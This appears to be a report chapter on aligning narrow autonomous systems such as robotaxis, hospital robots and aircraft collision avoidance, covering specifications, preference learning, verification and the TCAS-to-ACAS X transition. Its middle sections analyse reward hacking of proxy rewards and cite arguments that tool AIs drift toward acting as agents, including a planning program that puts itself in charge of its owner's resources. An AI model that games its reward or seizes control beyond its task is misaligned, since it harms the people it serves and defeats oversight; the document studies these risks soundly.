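# Aligning autonomous systems that do one job: specifying human preferences and checking that they are met

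## What alignment means for a machine with one job

A narrow system is an autonomous system that does one kind of task in a limited set of conditions. For example, the collision avoidance system on an airliner tracks nearby aircraft and directs the pilots to climb or descend when one comes too close. A driverless taxi is also a narrow system, though its task is much harder. A general-purpose AI system, such as a chatbot, will instead attempt almost any request.

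Alignment is the match between what a system does and what the people it serves or affects want it to do. The word comes from research on general-purpose AI, where one worry is that a very capable system might pursue goals its makers did not intend. The questions are more concrete for a narrow system, such as how close a car may pass a cyclist, how low a patient's blood sugar may fall before a pump cuts the insulin, and who gets to choose these numbers.

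### The conditions a system is meant for

Road engineers call the limits of a system's job its operational design domain. The term comes from a standard by the engineering society SAE International. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) gives the standard's definition as the conditions in which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". These can include places, times of day, weather and types of road. Standardland's online entry *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that drives only inside a mapped area, in daylight and at 25 mph or less. Domains also need official approval in some places. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved one for the robotaxi company Waymo on 21 November 2025, and Waymo attached the domain's statement and map to a filing with the state's utilities commission.

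The same idea applies in aviation, though engineers there may call it something else. A typical collision avoidance system can help avoid only aircraft that carry a transponder, a radio that replies when another aircraft queries it. The system also does not issue commands to descend near the ground.

Under guidance from the University of York, a developer who has stated a vehicle's operating domain should show that the vehicle is safe inside it, that it detects when the domain's conditions no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state, perhaps by handing control to a human driver. A developer who cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough may have to restrict the domain further. Having that option is one reason to think that narrow systems are easier to align.

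### How the word reached the road

For most of the history of such machines, the engineers who built them talked about requirements and safety rather than alignment. They wrote down what the system had to do, then traced each requirement through the design to a test. Machine learning disrupted this routine, because a system that learns from data may have no document that describes its behaviour. Koopman and Wagner (2016) argued in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* that the training data for such a system "forms de facto requirements". If a moderately rare situation is missing from the data, then in effect nobody has specified what the system should do in it.

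Developers of driverless vehicles adopted the newer term "alignment" in the 2020s, some with little enthusiasm. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, a post for the driverless-truck developer Aurora, called it the "buzzword du jour" for AI doing what we want it to do. Aurora also wrote that its approach "solves the alignment problem for self-driving vehicles". Daniel Langkilde, who runs the driving-data company Kognic, called alignment "a rather new term" in an SAE Media interview, *Tuning-Up AI's 'Understanding' to Make Safer ADAS, AVs*, and defined it as a system behaving consistently with people's preferences or goals. By July 2026 the term was more accepted. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) listed "preference-based alignment" as one of four main families of methods for refining a driving model after its first training. Some developers still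 use the older vocabulary, as Waymo does in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025).

Safety and alignment overlap but differ. A taxi that never leaves its depot injures nobody, but it is useless to passengers. Alignment also depends on whose wishes count. *When is misalignment just a bug*, a 2026 essay by an engineer who verifies driving systems, defines an aligned system as one that reliably does what its "principals" (the people it acts for) intend. This report uses a wider definition, because a cyclist whom a robotaxi overtakes has a stake in how it drives even though it doesn't act for the cyclist.

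### A decision problem in a corridor

Engineers often describe the work of a narrow system as a sequential decision problem, which is a series of choices where each one affects the situation in which the next is made. Suppose a hospital robot has to cross a corridor without bumping into anyone, and someone is in the way. The problem has five parts.

| Part | What it is | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
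| State | The situation at one moment | Someone is in the way, or the way is clear |
| Action | Something the robot can do | Wait one second, or go |
| Transition probabilities | How likely each next state is, given the present state and the action | After each second of waiting, the way is clear with probability 0.5. If the robot goes while someone is in the way, it bumps into them with probability 0.1 and otherwise gets across. If the way is clear, it always gets across |
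| Reward | A number for each outcome | +10 for getting across, −1 for each second of waiting, −100 for a bump |
| Policy | The rule for choosing an action in each state | For example, "wait until the way is clear, then go" |

The best policy has the highest expected total reward. Going at once has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1. Waiting takes 1/0.5 = 2 seconds on average, so its expected reward is 10 − 2 = 8. The robot therefore waits, which is what anyone would want it to do.

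(In longer problems designers often make later rewards count for less. Yang and colleagues write the total as R = Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is usually a little below 1. Here γ is 1.)

If the designer had set the penalty for a bump at 5 instead of 100, going at once would be worth 9 − 0.5 = 8.5, which is more than 8. The robot would then push through and hit one person in ten, even though nothing in the program is broken.

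The second way to get a bad result is less obvious. If the penalty stays at its original 100 but the robot moves to a busier corridor, where the way clears with probability only 0.05 each second, the average wait is 20 seconds and waiting is worth 10 − 20 = −10. Going at once is still worth −1, so the robot goes without waiting. The designer never decided that avoiding a 20-second wait justified a one-in-ten chance of hitting a patient. The numbers implied that trade from the start, but it didn't affect what the robot did in the quiet corridor. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which people built or tested a system and those it meets in use.

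### Four ways to state a preference

A specification is the written or learned statement of what the system should do. The corridor robot's reward is one form of specification.

A hard rule, which engineers also call an invariant, is a requirement that the system may not trade off against anything else, such as never moving while a person is within a metre. Bagnell's example is that the truck will not leave the roadway. He argues that such rules matter most in very rare situations, such as wrong-way traffic on a motorway, where even expert drivers have little experience to learn from. He also points out that nobody can write a rule about the roadway unless the system has a meaningful notion of "roadway". The drawback of a hard rule is that it can be too restrictive. Under the one-metre rule, the robot in the busy corridor might stand still all afternoon.

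A target range sets a lower and an upper limit. For example, the robot should cross at between 0.5 and 1 metre per second, and an insulin pump should keep blood sugar between two values. A range is easy to explain and check, but a range alone doesn't specify how much worse a large miss is than a small one, or whether a miss below the range is worse than one above it.

A weighted score adds several goals together, as the corridor reward does. Yang and colleagues describe driving scores that combine collision avoidance, staying within the drivable area, comfort and progress. Such scores take little computation and are easy to reproduce, but they often leave out things that any passenger would notice, such as whether a lane change looks natural or whether the car gives way at the right moment.

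The last approach is to infer the reward from what people do or choose. The system can copy expert behaviour directly, or it can work out a reward function under which that behaviour would score well, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues illustrate a weakness of copying with two planned paths that are equally far from the path an expert drove. One involves needless hard braking and the other is smooth, but a measure of distance from the expert's path gives them the same score.

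A person who sees the two paths side by side can say which is better, and this is the appeal of such judgements, called preference comparisons. *What is narrow value learning?*, an essay on learning the behaviour people want in a single domain, adds that people can often judge a performance they could not give themselves, whereas imitation limits a system to the skill of the person it copies.

To get from comparisons to numbers, researchers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two options, the probability that a person prefers A is

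P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Let A be "the robot waits for the person to pass", with a reward of 2, and B be "the robot slips by behind them", with a reward of 1. Then P = 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 0.73, so about 73 people in 100 should choose A. If the rewards were equal, P would be 0.5. In practice, the choices are known and the rewards have to be estimated from them. If 80 people in 100 choose A, the best-fitting rewards differ by ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. P depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 5 to both doesn't change it.

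The formula doesn't show how much people disagree. Eighty choices of A out of 100 might come from people who all lean mildly towards A, or from 80 who are certain of A and 20 who are equally certain of B. The model gives 1.39 in both cases, and a robot that maximises the resulting reward will do A every time.

Some methods skip the separate reward function and adjust the policy directly. Yang and colleagues treat direct preference optimisation as the representative method. It uses the same S-shaped curve, but replaces r(A) with a measure of how much more likely the new policy is to choose A than the old policy was. The comparisons need not come from asking people. Yang and colleagues describe one driving method that builds its pairs from moments when a human expert took the wheel, and another in which an AI model generates the pairs. They warn that training may achieve little if the two paths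 in a pair do not differ in anything people care about.

### Meeting the specification and meeting the need

Verification is checking that a system meets its specification. Validation is checking that the system does what people wanted in real use, which also tests the specification itself. *A Framework for Test and Analysis* (Pezzè and Young, 2008), a chapter of a software-testing textbook, describes verification as comparing two descriptions with each other and validation as comparing a description with actual needs. Verification can be precise, but validation always involves human judgement, which leaves room for misunderstanding.

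Even verification is rarely complete. Pezzè and Young give the example of a program that only adds two 32-bit whole numbers. It has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so testing them all at one per nanosecond would take nearly 600 years. (The book gives 30,000 years, which is an arithmetic error.) Mathematical proof can replace exhaustive testing for some properties, but the property must be stated precisely, and a requirement like "drives considerately" is too vague to prove.

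So engineers also search for failures. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews programs that do this without looking inside the system. Stanford AI Lab's *Black box safety validation* describes the usual arrangement, in which the driving policy or collision avoidance system runs in a simulated world and an adversary program adds sensor noise, bad weather or awkward behaviour by others until the system fails. The simulation is a weak point because, as *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) notes, simulations are often either too simple to be convincing or too complex to run enough times. These sources call the work validation, but by the definitions above, a search for breaches of a written rule is verification, because somebody still has to write down what counts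 as a failure.

A 1993 accident at Warsaw shows what can happen when a system does exactly what its specification requires. The Airbus A320 has wing panels that destroy lift after landing and engines that can reverse their thrust. Using either in flight would be dangerous, so automatic systems kept both locked until the aircraft was on the ground. The specification defined "on the ground" as a load of at least 6,300 kg on each of the two main landing gears. For the wing panels, wheel speeds above 72 knots on both sides also counted.

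On 14 September a Lufthansa A320 came in too fast, with a tailwind, in heavy rain, and banked to the right against the crosswind. Its right wheels touched the runway 770 metres from the start. The left wheels came down nine seconds and 755 metres later, and the panels and reversers unlocked only then. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died. The investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause, since the pilots could still have abandoned the landing, but also found that the design had limited their use of the brakes. The locks had worked as specified. The pilots needed an aircraft that would brake once it had landed, but on a wet runway in a crosswind the written condition was met too late.

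In *Spec bugs*, Hollander (2025) calls this kind of fault a spec bug, meaning that the written requirements miss or misstate something people want from the system. Hollander runs the technical side of a company that sells verification tools, so he has an interest in making the problem look large. But it is hard to dispute his main observation that such bugs are obvious once found, yet nobody can list them in advance. His example is a delivery robot that blocked a wheelchair user from reaching the pavement. He writes that probably nobody had thought a robot doing nothing could be unsafe.

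That case is less clear than Hollander suggests. It happened in Pittsburgh in 2019 to Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student. In Ackerman's account, on the site of the NCDJ, a centre for disability journalism, the robot sat motionless on the kerb ramp while the traffic light turned green, with Ackerman still in the road. A spokesman for the manufacturer, Starship, told the student newspaper, The Pitt News, that its robots are meant to wait behind the ramp and blamed a mapping error at that junction (*Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns*). If so, the specification was sound and the robot failed to follow it, which is a verification problem. But Ackerman doubted that the robots could wait anywhere without causing the same trouble, in which case the specification was wrong. Starship had tested its robots with disability organisations beforehand, but two of the three that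 the spokesman named work mainly with blind people.

Sorting out such a case takes four questions, and they are the ones to ask of every system in the chapters that follow:

1. What did the specification ask for, and in which form: rule, range, score or examples?
2. Who decided it, and did they include the people who would live with the result?
3. How did anyone check the system, against the specification and against real use?
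4. What slipped through?

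## Why a narrow domain might be easier to align, and why it might not

One argument that narrow systems are easier to align is that they have less to learn about people. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two extremes of value learning in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on Arbital. An ambitious system learns what a person wants in the very long term, well enough to keep pursuing it if the person died tomorrow. A narrow system learns the smaller goals the person has now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without creating new ones.

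Christiano thinks it unclear how anyone would build the ambitious kind of system, even with unlimited computing power. People give inconsistent answers to simple questions, such as how to balance their own welfare against that of others. The system would also need views on technologies that nobody has invented yet. Where people's preferences are vague or contradictory, the narrow kind only has to do as well as a human would.

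Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, uses the term a little differently. *What is narrow value learning?* applies it to any method that produces the behaviour people want in some domain, with no expectation that it will work in new circumstances. Christiano's definition concerns the goals a system learns rather than its behaviour. A car that merely copies a good driver's steering fits Shah's definition but may not fit Christiano's, because it may have learned no goals. When a reader raised this, Shah replied that the two definitions describe the same thing, since a car that copied the driver well enough would have to learn the driver's goals.

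Shah's definition suits machines like pumps and cars better, because many of them follow rules or targets that people wrote instead of inferring goals. It also makes narrowness a matter of degree. The domain is very small for a system that works out which food someone likes and very large for one that works out their life goals.

Shah attributes the difficulty of the ambitious kind to novel situations, where people have not yet developed criteria for judging what happens, so the system has no settled preference to learn. A situation can be rare without being novel in this sense. Few drivers have met a loose horse on a motorway, but nearly all know they would want the car to slow down and avoid it. A narrow system may meet many rare situations, but it should meet few where people have no idea what they want.

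The rest of the case for narrow systems consists of six claims, which the cases in later chapters can test.

| Claim | What the cases should show if it is true |
|---|---|
| Designers have fewer outcomes to value | Nobody forgot an outcome that mattered |
| Rules and experts already exist | They agree, and they cover what comes up in use |
| The design limits what the system can do | The system did no serious harm while staying within its limits |
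| Tests can resemble real use | Testers found the serious faults before the public did |
| People can see failures and correct them | Faults came to light quickly and did not return after the fix |
| A narrow product stays narrow | Its domain grew no faster than the evidence that it was safe |

### Fewer outcomes to value

An insulin pump affects a patient's blood sugar and a few other things, while a chatbot may affect almost anything its users care about. So the pump's designer can at least hope to list everything that matters.

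In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens to the things people care about that a designer leaves out of a robot's reward. In their model, people care about L features of the world and want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The reward includes only J of these features, with J less than L. They prove that if the robot settles into a final state, every feature missing from the reward will be at its lowest possible value. If a missing feature were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on a feature in the reward and score higher, so it would not yet have settled.

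Their example is a system that recommends online content, but a similar calculation applies to a car. Suppose people care equally about speed, a smooth ride, room for cyclists and courtesy to other drivers. Each gets a score of 0 or more, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with a score of 5 on each. If the car's reward includes only speed and smoothness, it will raise both to √50, or about 7.1, and leave the other two at 0. Its reward rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total that people care about falls from 20 to 14.1.

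The size of the loss depends on how far the missing features can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss has no limit if pushing the world too far in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state, and at least one missing feature can fall far enough. This suggests that designers can protect a narrow system either by listing every feature or by limiting how far the ones they may have missed can fall. For example, a delivery robot that cannot exceed walking pace can do only limited damage to things its designer never thought of.

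Real developers usually stop optimising well before the limit. But in the recommender example, the true value rose at first and fell only later, so good early results do not prove that the list is complete.

### Existing rules and experts

Drivers already have a highway code, and doctors have treatment guidelines. A designer can start from these and ask experts about whatever is missing. No comparable set of rules covers everything people ask of a chatbot.

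But written rules are always incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a robot's reward to a contract, since both set out what an agent will gain from its actions. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 has gaps. The parties probably don't intend the buyer to pay for rotten peas, or the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop. Contracts have such gaps because people cannot think of every situation, writing more terms costs money, and a court could not check some terms. Rewards have gaps for similar reasons, and the paper calls the resulting errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

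People cope with incomplete contracts because they know much more than the contract contains. Suppose a company pays a worker for each box they carry across a room, and one day there is a vase in the way. The contract does not mention vases, but the worker walks round it because they know that if they break it they may have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for each box will go straight into the vase. The people who write a highway code likewise leave out much of what a driver needs to know, because their readers know it already. A self-driving car given only the written rules lacks that knowledge.

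Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use driving to illustrate another problem. It is fairly easy to reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but hard to reward it for accommodating other drivers. Economists have studied the same problem in human jobs. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. The economists' remedy is to weaken the reward for what is easy to measure. For a car, that could mean giving a smaller reward for arriving quickly.

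In the longer term, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to fill gaps as people do, by consulting the laws and customs around them. They do not think designers can simply write those customs in, because the right answer varies too much with the situation. The vase hardly matters if the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, but it may matter a great deal if it is sacred to those patients.

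A narrow system has a simpler option: it can stop or call a human when its rules don't cover a situation. This works only if the system can recognise such situations and stopping is safe. In Pittsburgh, a stationary robot put Emily Ackerman in danger by blocking her way off the road. Experts are also less helpful when they disagree, because the designer then has to decide whose judgement to follow.

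### Actions limited by design

An insulin pump can deliver insulin faster, slower or not at all, but it cannot send an email or borrow money. Limits like these should protect people even when the reward is wrong, and some mathematics supports this idea.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy, meaning a reward that stands in for what people really want. Let J₁(π) be the expected true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) its expected proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if the system can choose between two policies π and π′ for which

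J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. A tie on either reward does not count. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy score can never lower the true one.

Whether such a pair exists depends on which policies are available. Suppose a hospital robot has three ways to deliver medicine down a busy corridor.

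| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: wait until the corridor is clear | 10 | 5 |
| B: take the long way round | 6 | 2 |
| C: push through the crowd | 0 | 2 |

This is a poor proxy, since it gives a detour and a collision the same score. But it is unhackable. A beats B and C on both rewards, and B and C tie on the proxy. (Unhackable does not mean good. If A became unavailable, the robot would have no reason to prefer B to C.)

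Suppose the robot can also choose at random, waiting half the time and pushing through the other half. This mixture has a true reward of 5 and a proxy reward of 3.5. Compared with B, it is worse for patients (5 against 6) but better on the proxy (3.5 against 2), so the proxy is now hackable. Mixing only B and C would not have made it hackable, because every such mixture scores 2 on the proxy.

The proxy is safe with every mixture of the three only if it preserves the proportions between their true rewards as well as the order. B's true reward lies 60% of the way from C's to A's, so B's proxy reward would have to be 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8.

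Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for problems with finitely many states and actions. If the system can use any randomised policy, an unhackable proxy must rank policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The same holds if we consider only policies that score close to the best, or only those that are nearly deterministic. But if the set of policies is finite, there is always an imperfect proxy that is unhackable.

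*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the result for finite lists also requires that the policies' visit counts, plotted as points, do not all lie on one straight line. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Two points always lie on a line, and a proxy can only rank two policies correctly, reverse them or tie them, so it cannot be imperfect but still useful. In the robot example, each policy is a single choice, so the visit counts are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). These points form a triangle, so the condition holds.

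These results favour narrow systems less clearly than they may seem to. Skalse and colleagues warn that a reward for a narrow task is itself a proxy for everything else people value, and will be hackable if all policies are available. Restricting the available policies might therefore give protection that narrowing the goals alone does not. They conclude that developers who rely on rewards must limit either the policies available or the optimisation.

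Limiting policies is harder than limiting actions. A robot with two actions and 20 possible situations has 2²⁰ deterministic policies, about a million. The theorem also guarantees only that a safe proxy exists for such a list, not that the designer's proxy is safe. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a particular repaired reward is unhackable, but only on a set of two policies: a reference policy and the policy that is best under that reward.

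However, Skalse and colleagues define hackability very strictly. A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward, even if training would never find those policies. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would earn a low proxy reward and a high true one, but Skalse and colleagues think a robot is very unlikely to discover this while learning to wash dishes. The theorems therefore show when a guarantee against hacking is possible, but not how often real systems go wrong.

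### Tests drawn from the conditions of use

A developer whose car will drive only in one mapped city can test it on the streets where customers will use it, whereas a chatbot's developer cannot test most of what people will ask it to do. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that stable products with a specific purpose are well suited to extensive testing before release.

Yet even one city's roads hold an enormous variety of rare situations. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, each of which turns up once in 100 million miles. Together they turn up once every 10,000 miles. A test of a million miles will meet about 100 of them, nearly all of different kinds, which leaves about 9,900 kinds that the testers have never seen. Once in service, the car will still meet something new to it about every 10,000 miles. (How much a clean test record reveals about the rate of failures is a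 separate question, which the Waymo case takes up.)

Data from human experts only partly fills the gap. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen points out that experts avoid the most catastrophic mistakes, so records of their work contain few examples of them. A system that learns from such records may do badly outside routine use.

Developers can create rare situations in simulation, but the simulator may not match how the world responds. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that such an error can reverse the ranking of two policies, much as a bad proxy can. Even when the developer is choosing from a finite list of policies, a useful but imperfect model is not guaranteed to be safe. A developer who uses a simulator to choose between two driving policies therefore needs some check against real roads.

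The other replies rely on the system being narrow. The developer can shrink the domain, have the car pull over when conditions change, or add hard rules like Aurora's. Most rare situations are also not novel in Shah's sense, so people can usually say what the car should have done once somebody thinks to ask.

### Failures that people can see and correct

When a driverless car stops in the wrong place, somebody usually notices within minutes, whereas the effects of slightly bad career advice from a chatbot may take years to appear. Developers of narrow systems can also pool experience. Drexler's example is self-driving cars, whose developers can learn from millions of miles of driving a day.

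To study correction, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let a human in their model revise the robot's reward or switch the robot off at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch the robot off at once, because it might destroy a large amount of something valuable for a tiny gain in its reward.

The result improves if the robot never wastes resources. The human can then write a reward covering the features that currently matter most, and replace it when other features become more important. This guarantees steady improvement, as long as the robot does not change the world too much between revisions. If the robot can also hold every feature outside the reward constant, repeated revision leads to the best possible outcome. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

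In the car example, the developer would add room for cyclists to the reward, but would first have to hear that they had none. A passenger can rate the ride in an app, while a frightened cyclist may not know whom to tell. The condition about the pace of change can also fail, because a software update may reach a whole fleet overnight. Some failures are also fatal the first time, as at Warsaw.

### A product that stays narrow

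All of this assumes that a narrow system will stay narrow. Drexler argues that there is little practical reason to build anything else, because many task-focused services could together do whatever a single general agent could do. The main example is a translation system, which takes in text, returns text and is then finished. It may need deep knowledge of history or chemistry to translate well, but that knowledge gives it no goals beyond the translation.

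Drexler also disputes the idea that stronger optimisation always makes a system more dangerous. Optimising a machine for one job removes abilities that the job doesn't need, which is why a racing car cannot carry a load of passengers. The argument requires that the task have limits in space, time and scope, and that the system's objective penalise resource use and unwanted side effects. Penalising side effects is hard because somebody has to know what they are, and an incomplete list was the original problem. Translation is also an easier case than driving, since a person can often read a translation before acting on it.

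Branwen argues that competition will instead favour systems that act for themselves. One reason is speed. If human approval takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. Another is that customers want results, and would rather be at their destination than have good directions to it. Branwen adds that systems which act learn better, because they can choose what to try. The Go program AlphaGo reached a professional level by predicting human moves, but needed to play against itself to become superhuman.

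An AI built as a tool may still come to act like an agent. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking a planning program for the best way to use its owner's resources. The program is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that engineers cannot simply choose to produce docile tools, because training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent.

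Branwen contrasts systems that advise with systems that act, but a system that acts can still be narrow. A driverless truck acts without human approval, but it still only drives. So the argument is better evidence that human checks will disappear than that domains will grow. A simpler reason for domains to grow is commercial, since a company whose car works in one city will want to sell rides in the next. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, and both are strong in aviation and medicine.

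The most recent objection is that developers now build narrow products from general models. In 2019 Drexler wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. Today the same large model can translate, write code and make plans, and developers adapt such models to particular jobs, including driving. The product's limits then have to come from what surrounds the model. Drexler's partial answer was that developers can control a system at its boundaries even if they do not understand its inner workings. A general model in a car can still only steer, accelerate and brake. But Drexler also relied on keeping irrelevant information out of the system, and that protection is largely gone when the model has learned from much of the internet.

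The same broad training may help with incomplete rules. Drexler suggested that systems could learn from text and video to predict what people would approve of, and that these predictions could set common-sense limits on other systems. A model trained on millions of stories about people and their belongings is more likely to predict that someone will mind if the vase is broken.

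## Aircraft collision avoidance: costs tuned to what pilots and regulators preferred

After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, US authorities began work on a last-resort system to guide pilots when air traffic control failed. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) came into broad use only in the mid-1990s, and large airliners must now carry it. In 2018 the standards body RTCA accepted a successor, ACAS X. TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, whereas ACAS X picks the action with the lowest expected cost, so somebody had to decide how bad a needless alarm is compared with a near-collision.

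Both systems give two kinds of warning. A traffic alert tells the pilots that another aircraft is near. A resolution advisory, which usually comes 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, tells them to climb or descend, or not to. On airliners the pilots carry out the advice themselves. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer point out in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that this makes the design harder. If the designers assume that pilots always respond in the same way, the system can become less safe when they don't.

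### Why TCAS became hard to change

TCAS first assumes that both aircraft will keep their present speed and direction. If this would bring them too close too soon, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, allows the pilot five seconds to react, and picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap. It then chooses the gentlest instruction in that direction that leaves enough vertical room, for example 400 feet. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) adds that the real logic needs many more rules, for cases such as poor tracking data or a change of direction during an encounter.

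In simulations, TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both do and both crews follow its instructions. In July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, one crew received a TCAS instruction to climb and an instruction from the controller to descend. The crew descended and hit a cargo aircraft whose own TCAS had also issued an instruction to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

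TCAS could already reverse its advice when circumstances changed, but if one pilot went against the advice, the reversal might come too late or not at all. European analysts had identified this fault in early 2000, and it turned up in incidents in Japan, Belgium, France and Germany before the collision. Engineers later corrected it in version 7.1. Such corrections are slow because, as Katz and colleagues explain, changing any rule can affect both the collision risk and the number of alarms in ways that are hard to predict. Even a small change needs extensive analysis before regulators will approve it.

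Traffic grew denser than the designers had assumed, and TCAS gave more warnings about aircraft that posed no danger. Smith (2013) reports in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* that these warnings were so frequent near some closely spaced parallel runways that pilots often switched off resolution advisories during the approach. Needless alarms are therefore a safety problem as well as a nuisance, because pilots who switch off the advisories also miss the ones they need.

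### A table of costs

ACAS X replaces most of the rules with a large table of numbers. Engineers compute the table in advance, and the equipment on the aircraft only has to look things up. In the version for airliners, which gives vertical advice, five variables describe each situation:

- the difference in height between the two aircraft
- the vertical speed of the pilot's own aircraft
- the vertical speed of the other aircraft, which engineers call the intruder
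- the advice that the pilot has already received
- the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation.

The last variable summarizes the horizontal situation in one number, because vertical advice cannot change that situation and a table with every horizontal variable would be too big to compute.

The table gives the expected cost of each possible piece of advice in each situation. The largest cost is for a near-collision, which engineers define as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Fewer than one in ten such events would be a collision. Issuing an advisory has a small cost, and so does strengthening one. Reversing one has a much larger cost, because pilots who hear "descend" five seconds after "climb" may stop trusting the system. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software* (Lepird, 2015) mentions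 dozens of other rewards and penalties for particular scenarios.

To fill in the table, engineers work backwards from the moment of conflict, a method called dynamic programming. The expected cost of action a in situation s is

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

C is the immediate cost, P is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and "min" means that the system will then take the lowest-cost action a′. The probabilities treat the intruder's vertical acceleration as random and allow for a delay before the pilot responds.

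A small version of the problem can be worked out by hand. Suppose we measure the height gap in steps of 200 feet, and a gap of 0 at the moment of conflict costs 100. An advisory costs 10 and always widens the gap by one step. If the system issues no advisory, the gap changes at random every 10 seconds. A gap of 0 stays at 0 or grows to 1 with equal probability. Any larger gap shrinks or grows by one step, with probability ¼ each, and otherwise stays the same.

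With 10 seconds left and a gap of 1, silence has an expected cost of ¼ × 100 = 25. An advisory costs 10, so it is better. We find the lowest cost for each of the other gaps in the same way, then use these costs to compare the choices with 20 seconds left. From a gap of 1, silence leads to gaps of 0, 1 or 2, whose lowest costs are 10, 10 and 0. Its expected cost is ¼ × 10 + ½ × 10 + ¼ × 0 = 7.5, which is less than the 10 for an advisory.

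| Gap | Silence, 10 seconds left | Advisory, 10 seconds left | Silence, 20 seconds left | Advisory, 20 seconds left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | **10** | **10** | 20 |
| 1 | 25 | **10** | **7.5** | 10 |
| 2 | **0** | 10 | **2.5** | 10 |

The cheaper choice is in bold. With 20 seconds left it is always better to wait, because the gap may widen by itself and there is still time to act if it doesn't. (The example charges for every advisory afresh. The real system can charge less for continuing one, which is why the table needs to include the previous advice.)

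The cost assigned to an advisory determines how much risk of a near-collision the system will tolerate. At a cost of 10, the system issues an advisory in the last 10 seconds whenever that risk is above 10%. If the designers raised the cost to 30, staying silent at a gap of 1 would have a lower expected cost than issuing an advisory (25 against 30), so the system would accept a 25% chance of a near-collision to avoid disturbing the pilot.

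Costs can also produce behaviour that a pilot might not expect. Katz and colleagues plot a simplified policy that gives no advice when a collision is so close that neither climbing nor descending would prevent it. Advice at that point would add a cost without preventing the collision, so giving none has the lowest total cost.

In flight, the sensors never measure the situation exactly. ACAS X therefore keeps a list of possible situations with a probability for each, averages each action's cost over the list, and chooses the action with the lowest average. In the example, suppose there are 10 seconds left and the gap is equally likely to be 1 or 2. Silence then has an average cost of ½ × 25 + ½ × 0 = 12.5, so the system issues an advisory. If the probability of a gap of 1 were only 30%, the average cost of silence would be 7.5 and the system would wait.

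Some requirements do not fit in the table, so ACAS X adds further costs during the flight. Near the ground, it adds a cost to descending. When two equipped aircraft meet, one chooses first and sends a message such as "Do Not Climb". The other then adds a very large cost to every climb, which works much like a hard rule even though it is still summed with the other costs.

An engineer interviewed by the Flight Safety Foundation compared changing ACAS X to tuning a radio with three knobs, one each for the estimate of the present situation, the model of how aircraft move, and the costs. Tuning these is easier than rewriting TCAS, but someone still has to specify what a good result would be.

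### Asking pilots and regulators what they preferred

The designers could not simply minimise near-collisions, because the resulting system would alert pilots too often to be useful. They also could not ask experts for the right costs, because changing one cost affects the system's behaviour in complicated ways that only simulation can reveal. Evaluating each set of costs took 20 to 25 minutes, even on a cluster of 512 computing nodes.

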